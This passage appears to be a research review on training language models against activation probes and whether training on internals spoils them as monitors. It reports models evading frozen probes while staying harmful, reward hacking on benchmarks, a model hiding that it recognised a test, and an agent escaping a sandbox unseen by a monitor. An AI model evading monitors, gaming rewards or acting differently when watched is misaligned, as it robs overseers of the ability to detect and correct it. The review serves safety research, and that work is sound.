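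Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, plainly or with stock phrases that raise the probe score. The reference model writes the plain answer 99% of the time and the padded one 1% of the time. The plain answer earns a reward of 0.5 and the padded one earns 1. A model that always wrote the padded answer would raise its average reward from 0.505 to 1, and its divergence from the reference would be $\ln(1/0.01)\approx 4.61$. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty's coefficient $\beta$:

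| $\beta$ | Penalty for always writing the padded answer | Share of padded answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.7% |

Now suppose that training leaves the two probabilities at 99% and 1% and changes only the hidden activations, so that the probe gives both answers a reward of 1. The average reward is again 1, but the divergence is $0.99\ln(0.99/0.99)+0.01\ln(0.01/0.01)=0$, so the KL penalty is zero for any value of $\beta$. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model rules this solution out.

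This happened in the frozen-probe runs by Libon and colleagues. The runs used large KL coefficients, 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral, and the probe loss still fell to zero. The models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The KL penalty covered only harmless requests, so it also did not directly limit the trained model's replies to harmful ones.

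A larger coefficient also limits useful changes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* trained a model to write mathematics problems and programming puzzles that a second model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. The reward came from a probe that estimated whether a task fell in this range. With a low coefficient, more tasks fell in the range, but the first model kept returning to the same few topics, and a mathematics run with a coefficient of 0.02 collapsed completely. Raising the coefficient reduced the repetition, but it also reduced the increase in tasks within the range.

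A strong penalty reduced deception in the lie-detector study, mainly when the detector missed many lies. But Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether frontier developers could use such a strong penalty, because training pipelines for reasoning models use smaller and smaller penalty coefficients.

### Limiting what a probe score can earn

The Countdown model collapsed when the probe supplied the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy also designed three ways to give the probe less influence while keeping the program that checks the arithmetic.

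One design multiplies the checker's score by the probe's probability. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1 from the checker, so its reward can't exceed 0.1 even with a perfect probe score, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. After 100 steps, there was no collapse, and the model's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after the same training with the checker alone.

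The gain of 2.8 points may be noise. The 8,000 test responses consist of 16 responses to each of 500 puzzles, and responses to the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. The gain is highly significant if all the responses are treated as independent, but with one response per puzzle, the p-value is about 0.18.

The cap prevents a wrong answer from earning more reward than a correct one unless the correct answer's probe score is below 0.1. But the reward for a correct answer is still just its probe score, so training favours any phrasing that raises that score. If the model never solves a puzzle, the probe score also determines which wrong answer earns the most reward. Rewards for wrong answers differ by at most 0.1, although an algorithm that rescales the advantages can enlarge the effect of those differences.

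Another design uses the probe only to select responses for training. The model wrote eight responses to each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores affected the update. Their rewards came only from the checker, so a selected wrong answer still counted as wrong. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, a gain of 1.5 points, which Yeung and Ramaswamy say is not significant on the stricter test either.

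Selection changed the model's style. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which the project describes as committing early and getting it right, but this average also means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. The probe can still distort training, because wrong responses with low probe scores drop out of the update, so training never discourages them.

The remaining design uses the probe as a baseline. Each response's advantage is the checker's reward minus the average probe score of the *other* responses to the same puzzle. If the others average 0.6, a correct response has an advantage of 0.4, and a well-formed wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Raising a response's probe score doesn't improve its own advantage. The target is still the checker's reward, as with any baseline of this kind, and a bad probe would only make training noisier. Yeung and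 Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not test it against ordinary training, so whether it helps is unknown.

They conclude that results improve as the probe supplies less of the training signal. This may be true, but the run that failed was also the only one without the checker in the reward, so their experiments can't show whether it failed because the probe supplied too much of the signal or because the checker was missing. The distinction matters for honesty, where a developer usually wants a probe because no checker exists.

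A partial check may still be available. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, a puzzle that fails to run gets a fixed penalty, and the probe ranks only the valid ones. This balanced the usefulness and variety of tasks better than rewarding the probe score alone. The check does not catch valid puzzles that the probe overrates.

### Adding more probes

If two probes make different mistakes, a developer can use the lower of an answer's two scores as its reward. An answer then has to score well on both probes, whereas with an average, a very high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

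*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* tried this on the programming puzzles. It also tried pairing the original probe with one trained to recognise its mistakes, which were valid puzzles that the probe scored highly but that turned out too easy or too hard. The results come from running the second model on the puzzles, never from the probe:

| Reward | Puzzles of the right difficulty | Puzzles on the most common topic |
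|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 68.5% |
| Lower score of the original probe and the mistake probe | 15.3% | 32.1% |

Adding a second ordinary probe made little difference to the repetition. Adding the mistake probe instead removed the repetition and kept about half of the gain, though only in a single run. With the mistake probe alone, the generator switched to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and only 1.8% were of the right difficulty. The method also needs some access to the truth, because finding the mistakes required running the second model.

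Adding probes helps less when they share a weakness. If correct answers throughout the training data use stock phrasing, every probe fitted to that data can learn to detect the phrasing. A single shift in the activations can also satisfy many frozen probes at once. Libon and colleagues trained a model against 16 frozen nonlinear probes at one layer, and it evaded them much as it evaded a single linear probe. In the toxicity study, ten probes reduced toxic replies no more than one did, whether used as a loss term or as a source of preference labels.

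### What training, held-out and fresh probes reveal

After training, a researcher can test three kinds of probe on the model's new activations. The training probe, which was used to compute the loss, shows whether its direction still separates the classes. A held-out probe, fitted before training but not used in the loss, shows whether other directions from the original model still separate them. A fresh probe, fitted to the new activations, shows whether any linear direction separates them.

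| Training probe | Held-out probes | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The concept is still readable where it was before |
| Fails | Accurate | Accurate | Training mainly changed what the training probe reads |
| Fails | Fail | Accurate | The concept has moved to a direction that the old probes miss |
| Fails | Fail | Fails | The model lost the concept or encodes it nonlinearly, or the researcher had too few examples to fit a probe |

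If a probe fails because a constant shift has pushed its scores below the old threshold, lowering the threshold is enough to repair it. If the AUROC has fallen, the researcher needs a new direction.

The performance of old probes also changes a little under ordinary training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two later versions of its model, one tuned for chat and one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROCs changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets. Prasad and colleagues likewise expect a base model's probe to work on the trained model, because both start from the same weights.

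If a held-out probe's score drops by 0.01 after training on a probe loss, the change is probably unimportant, but a drop of 0.10 needs an explanation. The baseline for this comparison comes from probes that classify requests, and probes that judge a model's own answers may be less stable.

None of the patterns shows how the model behaves. In the Llama runs by Libon and colleagues, fresh linear probes for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.89 on the original model and 0.90 after the model was trained against either a frozen probe or a continuously updated one. The model kept giving harmful answers after training against the frozen probe, whereas training against the updated probe greatly reduced them.

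The labels for a fresh probe must come from people, a program or a separate classifier independently judging what the model wrote. Suppose the training probe has stopped flagging sarcastic insults, and a researcher uses it to label replies for a fresh probe. The fresh probe will learn to treat sarcastic insults as harmless, and its AUROC against those labels can still be perfect.

Using labelled text from another source avoids this circularity but measures something narrower. Libon and colleagues fitted their fresh probes to an existing collection of harmful and harmless answers. The AUROC of 0.90 therefore shows that the trained model's activations still differ between the two when it reads them, but not how well the probe would classify the unusual answers the model writes after training.

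### The AUROCs in the toxicity study

Wehner and Fritz measured all three kinds of probe, with labels from the text classifier:

| Training | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs labelled by the text classifier | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs labelled by one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs labelled by ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
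| Fine-tuning without a probe loss | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe in the loss | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes in the loss | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After preference training, toxicity was easiest to read in the models trained on probe labels, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. Wehner and Fritz think the model keeps the probe's features because it needs them to distinguish chosen from rejected replies. They argue that labels from a text classifier create no such need, because the model has no access to the classifier's representations.

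This explanation seems incomplete. The text classifier's pairs also contain a more toxic and a less toxic reply, so the model has to distinguish them too. With probe labels, the model is also trained only on which reply the probe picked, not on the representations behind that choice.

Noise could account for much of the difference. Each row is a single training run with one random seed and only two held-out and two fresh probes, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. In the text-classifier run, the fresh probes did worse than the held-out ones, although a fresh probe could in principle have found the held-out probe's direction and matched it. This suggests there was too little data to fit the fresh probes well. Only 11% of this model's replies were toxic, so a sample of 500 would contain about 55 toxic ones. If the AUROCs came from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates,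 the standard errors would be roughly 0.07 for the AUROC of 0.866 and 0.09 for the AUROC of 0.770.

The fine-tuning rows show slight evasion. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the probe loss. The difference is about twice the largest fall Tsatsos found. Newly trained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the gradient lets the model evade the probe directly, whereas preference training doesn't. But the probe loss barely changed toxicity in these runs, so it may have put too little pressure on the probes to test them properly.

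Wehner and Fritz also note that they can't tell from their checks whether the preference-trained models stopped producing toxic reasoning or still represent toxic content in a readable form while writing harmless replies.

### Refitting the probe during training

Refitting the probe to the model's current activations every few steps prevents the easiest way of gaming it, which is to shift the activations by a constant. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says refitting would probably make the method more effective, but he expects it to produce models that are hard to probe at all.

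The commenter who disagreed with Nanda argued that anyone who trains on a probe already accepts some risk that the model will adopt an encoding no refitted probe can detect. If refitting has worked so far, the commenter reasoned, the next round carries about the same risk as the last. Nanda answered that the pressure from many refits will eventually make the model unreadable to probes.

Nanda's conclusion doesn't require the risk to grow from round to round. If each round had an independent 1% risk of producing an unreadable encoding, the risk over 50 rounds would be about 39%. The commenter's argument works only if the risk per round is very small or falls after each successful refit.

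Libon and colleagues have since compared frozen probes with probes that kept learning after each model update and with probes fitted from scratch each time. Both kinds of refitting reduced harmful answers. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, training with continuously updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each layer and to 0.75 with a group of them.

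The concepts mostly stayed readable. Fresh linear probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, within 0.03 of the scores on the original models. The largest drop on any other dataset tested was from 0.97 to 0.91. Fitting new probes from scratch at every step did make some later layers harder to read, which is a mild form of what Nanda predicted. The harmfulness runs lasted only 50 steps and the honesty runs 30, so the results are evidence against a rapid loss of readability but offer little evidence about long training.

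Even with refitting, the model can still lower the probe loss by changing what it writes. Libon and colleagues refitted the probes on the same labelled answers throughout, so the probes never learned from the new kinds of text the model wrote. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests at the checkpoints they selected, and a large share of the replies, especially from Mistral, was broken text. These replies are safer than the original ones, but a harmfulness score alone would not distinguish them from clear refusals. The honesty-trained model, by contrast, stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

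A refitted probe can't serve as the final check either, because the model was trained against it. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping separate monitors for that check, even when the detector used in training is very accurate.

### What to measure

Before a study says that a probe loss worked, it should measure:

- how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, according to a judge that had no part in fitting the probe, compared with the same training without the probe loss;
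- the share of refusals, empty replies and broken text, along with performance on unrelated tasks;
- the training probe's AUROC and its hit rate at the original threshold, and its scores when the original model reads the same replies;
- the AUROC of held-out probes, compared with the change that ordinary training causes;
- the AUROC of fresh probes at several layers, with independent labels for the trained model's own replies;
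- how much all of these vary between training runs and as training continues.

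## Whether models should be trained on their own internal signals

Every check on that list depends on a measure that was not used in training. Training on a probe therefore has a drawback even when it goes well, because the probe is a poor test of the model afterwards. Some researchers think this drawback is so serious that developers should never train a model on its internal state. Others think too little is known yet to rule out such training.

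### The case for leaving internals out

The slogan for the first view comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025). The essay distinguishes a model's output, the method that produces it, and the technique a developer uses to analyse that method. It argues that developers should train only on the output, because they need the analysis technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. The rule covers both the model's activations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

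Bronson Schoen defended a similar view in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda's case for research on the subject. Schoen's main concern is keeping a detector that played no part in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations behind it. After training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage left to check. If the bad behaviour disappears, the model may simply have learned to hide it.

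Suppose half of the models a developer might produce are deceptive, and a probe-based test flags 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of being deceptive. If training on the probe teaches deceptive models to pass as often as honest ones, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being deceptive, the same as before the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that favours some training of this kind, accepts this part of the argument.

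But this is a reason to give up only one measure. To rule out all training on internals, critics also need to show that the damage spreads to other internal measures, or that developers will go ahead without checking whether it does. Schoen argues for the second, expecting companies to use any useful method and assume it doesn't teach models to hide things unless someone has already shown that it does. The precedent is optimising the chain of thought, which Schoen says Anthropic originally did and which OpenAI needed a whole paper to warn against. A company might remove reward hacking by training on an internal detector, then release the model despite having no other reliable detector.

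Nanda replies that outsiders would check, because it is easy to show that a method causes obfuscation. This seems too optimistic for closed models. Outsiders can train open models against probes, as Libon and colleagues did, but they can't fit a new probe to activations that only the developer can see.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further than Mowshowitz. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes him as arguing that even training on outputs rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and makes the remaining problems harder to find. His position is consistent, but it is also an objection to nearly all current alignment training. Wentworth's alternative is to write the right aim directly into the network, which would take a far better understanding of model internals than anyone has.

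### The case for finding out

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also starts from the fact that all training optimises a proxy, but draws the opposite conclusion. By convention, developers optimise behaviour freely, avoid optimising the chain of thought and don't bother with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. How much damage training on internals would do is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by probe, concept and training method.

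Some aims are also easier to specify in terms of the model's internals than its output. Nanda's examples are whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. The text could be identical either way.

Anthropic has since found internal evidence of the second kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

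This example supports both sides. The signal may be the best one available for training a model to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, but it may also be an auditor's best way to check whether that training worked. The case for training on an internal signal is therefore strongest where a separate test is hardest to find.

Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a good enough test to be worth protecting, writing "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." At the time, Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and Nanda considered those uses experimental. On this view, critics who show that training breaks an internal measure must also show that the measure was useful or that the training failed to improve the model.

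### Goodfire's argument and its commercial interest

The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training, which it calls intentional design. Prasad and colleagues present their work on hallucinations as the first demonstration of this approach. They argue that the behaviours developers most want to improve, such as factual accuracy and admitting ignorance, are also the most expensive to supervise, but that the model's activations already contain much of the information needed to supervise them.

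They suggest several reasons why a model might not use facts it has learned. It may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask models for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the model may check a fact in layers poorly connected to those that produce the answer. If any of these is right, training could improve behaviour by connecting existing knowledge to the output, which may be easier than hiding that knowledge from a probe.

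Goodfire responds to the worry that training on a probe spoils it as a test by reporting that its reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. The company concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, but calls the result "only a first data point". The result is good evidence that scoring answers with a frozen copy of the model leaves a probe usable, but it offers little evidence about training on a probe loss. It also concerns factual errors, not deliberate deception.

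Goodfire also sells Silico, a platform for designing and training models with these methods, and advertises it on the same page as the results. The company stands to gain if developers see training on internals as safe. A critic commenting on Nanda's post asked where investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from, if not from helping to train frontier models. Nanda thought a frontier company would rather build the method itself than pay much for it, and had gathered from conversations with Goodfire that helping to train frontier models wasn't its main plan. Goodfire's commercial interest makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

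Goodfire eventually aims to turn plain-language instructions into targeted changes to a model's weights. Critics object that if developers suppress the parts of an update they understand, the training pressure will shift to the parts they don't. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward make matters worse, and hopes for a general theory of which ones are safe. Without such a theory, developers have to work out whether each method is safe individually.

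Much of the dispute is therefore about facts:

- how much misbehaviour a method removes for each loss in readability;
- whether training on one internal measure damages the others;
- whether internal measures catch problems that other checks miss;
- whether developers would look for the damage before releasing a model.

### Training on some measures and keeping others

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should collect varied measures of good behaviour, train on some and save the rest for evaluation. If the saved measures catch most of the misbehaviour that the training measures miss, a developer can notice a bad model before release and try again.

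The post borrows an example from Matt MacDermott to show why saving a measure is worthwhile. Suppose 90% of the training recipes on a developer's list produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the developer trains on the test, every model learns to pass, and the chance of an aligned model stays at 10%. If the developer instead picks recipes at random and discards every model that fails, the chance that a surviving model is aligned is

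$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

The improvement is large, but only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full training runs, on average, to get one that does. The result also depends on what share of the recipes produce aligned models. If only 1% did, a model that passed would have about an 8% chance of being aligned.

A test held out of training also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 recipes that all produce misaligned models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Choosing between models by their test scores applies much weaker pressure than gradient descent, but the pressure grows with every attempt.

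A developer could also divide the measures by concept, training on some and keeping others, such as probes for deception, in reserve. Nanda guesses that training on internals to improve a skill, such as writing code with fewer unnecessary error handlers, would harm auditing much less than training on them to make a model safe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise favors training away careless work and reward hacking more than scheming, and says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

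Reward hacking is a difficult case for this division. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three capable open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common benchmarks. The researchers found a direction in the activations that accompanied the cheating, and associated it with gaming a metric and avoiding detection. Both ideas are close to deception, so training against this direction could also damage a deception probe the developer wanted to keep. Nanda raises the same worry about training against reward hacking.

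Goodfire proposes gentler uses of its probes, such as pausing a run when they detect cheating, or finding and fixing the broken tasks that encourage it before training continues. Fixing a task removes the reward for cheating on it, including cheating the probe would have missed. Tasks on which the probe misses all the cheating would stay broken, so there would still be some pressure towards undetected cheating, but much less than if every flagged answer lost reward.

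*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated training on internals to natural selection. Each round removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, and further capabilities training creates new ones. After many rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are the ones the tools can't detect. The post proposes allowing such training on two conditions. Developers must run their evaluations on the version from before the training and trust the new version no more than the earlier one, and they must make the earlier version as widely available as the new one.

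Evaluating the version of the model from before it was trained on its internals limits the damage if that training only hides a problem. But it can't show whether the training introduced a new problem, or whether it succeeded in making the model more honest. Developers would also have to start the next model's capabilities training from the old version, because any model built from the new one would already have been trained on internals.

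*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* even suggests that, with enough variety, developers could perhaps train on all of the measures at once, because honest behaviour would be the easiest way to satisfy them together. That may be true, but if it were false, developers would have no unused measure with which to find out.

### Knowing whether two measures fail together

Saving a second probe helps only if it catches what the training probe misses, and the usual statistics don't show this. Suppose two probes each catch 900 of 1,000 deceptive answers. Their misses might overlap a little or a lot:

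| | Both probes miss 10 answers | Both probes miss 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the probes agree | 820 | 960 |
| Training probe's misses that the saved probe catches | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

If training removed every deceptive answer that the training probe flags and left the rest unchanged, the saved probe would catch 90% of the remaining deceptive answers in one case and 20% in the other, although both probes started with the same 90% detection rate. The developer therefore needs to know how often the saved probe catches deceptive answers that the training probe misses, but a good training probe misses few. A test set with 500 deceptive answers would contain about 50 such misses, enough to estimate the saved probe's detection rate on them only to within about 14 percentage points.

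Even a good estimate describes the model before training, and two probes with different blind spots can still degrade together once training starts. If both probes have weight vectors of length 1, moving an activation along the training probe's direction changes the saved probe's score by the change in the training probe's score multiplied by the probes' cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.25, the average among Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes, a shift that lowers the training probe's score by 4 lowers the saved probe's by 1. With a similarity of 0.9, the same shift would lower the saved probe's score by 3.6.

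A developer could keep a probe out of the training loss for later checks, choosing one that points in a very different direction from the probe used in training. This protects only against simple shifts in the activations, not against wording that causes errors in every probe fitted to the same data. Fitting the held-out probe to different data, with labels from a different source, seems at least as important as choosing a different direction or layer.

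A different kind of tool, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, may be more independent. It uses two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to try to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and needs no labels for deception, so labelling mistakes in a probe's dataset can't carry over to the tool. The tool also describes the whole activation instead of measuring one direction, so moving a concept away from a probe's direction doesn't necessarily hide it from the tool.

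But both tools read the same activations. If the model learned to deceive in a way that left little trace at that layer and token, both could miss it. A describer trained on the original model might also misread activations that appear only after further training. Nanda makes the optimistic case that other internal tools may still work when linear probes fail, but says nobody knows whether this is true.

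The most direct way to find out whether the measures fail together is to train a model against one of them and then test the others on behaviour whose true labels are known. The result would apply only to the model, concept and amount of training tested. A developer could run the experiment on a small model first, but would then have to assume that the measures fail together in the same way in a large one.

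### Why internal monitors matter more now

The usual way to oversee an AI agent is to have another model read its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government. Until recently, developers who kept a model's internals out of training were mostly preserving a backup to this method. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents by reading their actions and reasoning are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

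The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. In another test, the institute asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. The version tested had its safeguards turned off and was told to escape, so these rates measure ability, not how often a model would try on its own.

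OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. These abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

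Anthropic's interpretability team gives the same concern as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

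These developments weaken Nanda's argument that there is little worth protecting. Internal tools now contribute to audits and live monitoring, so a training method that damaged them would do more harm than it would have when Nanda wrote. But the case for training on internals has become stronger too, because the text now gives trainers less information as well.

Frontier developers have published little about whether they train on internal signals. Nanda expected them not to in the near future, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes current practice as little or no training against such detectors. Lindsey describes uses such as catching misbehaviour during training and deployment and tracing its causes, neither of which requires a probe score in the reward. A monitor can still influence training through the people who read its alarms. If engineers change the data until the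 alarms stop, they are selecting for models that don't trigger the monitor, although far more slowly than a loss term would.

Nanda based this prediction mainly on engineering difficulty. Frontier training systems are complex and highly optimised, so a company would add internals to training only for a large gain. One commenter replied that the change would take at most a few days. Nanda conceded that using a probe score as a reward would be only "fairly annoying", since the company could rerun the model on each finished answer and read the activations. A company that already monitors activations in production has built some of what it would need.
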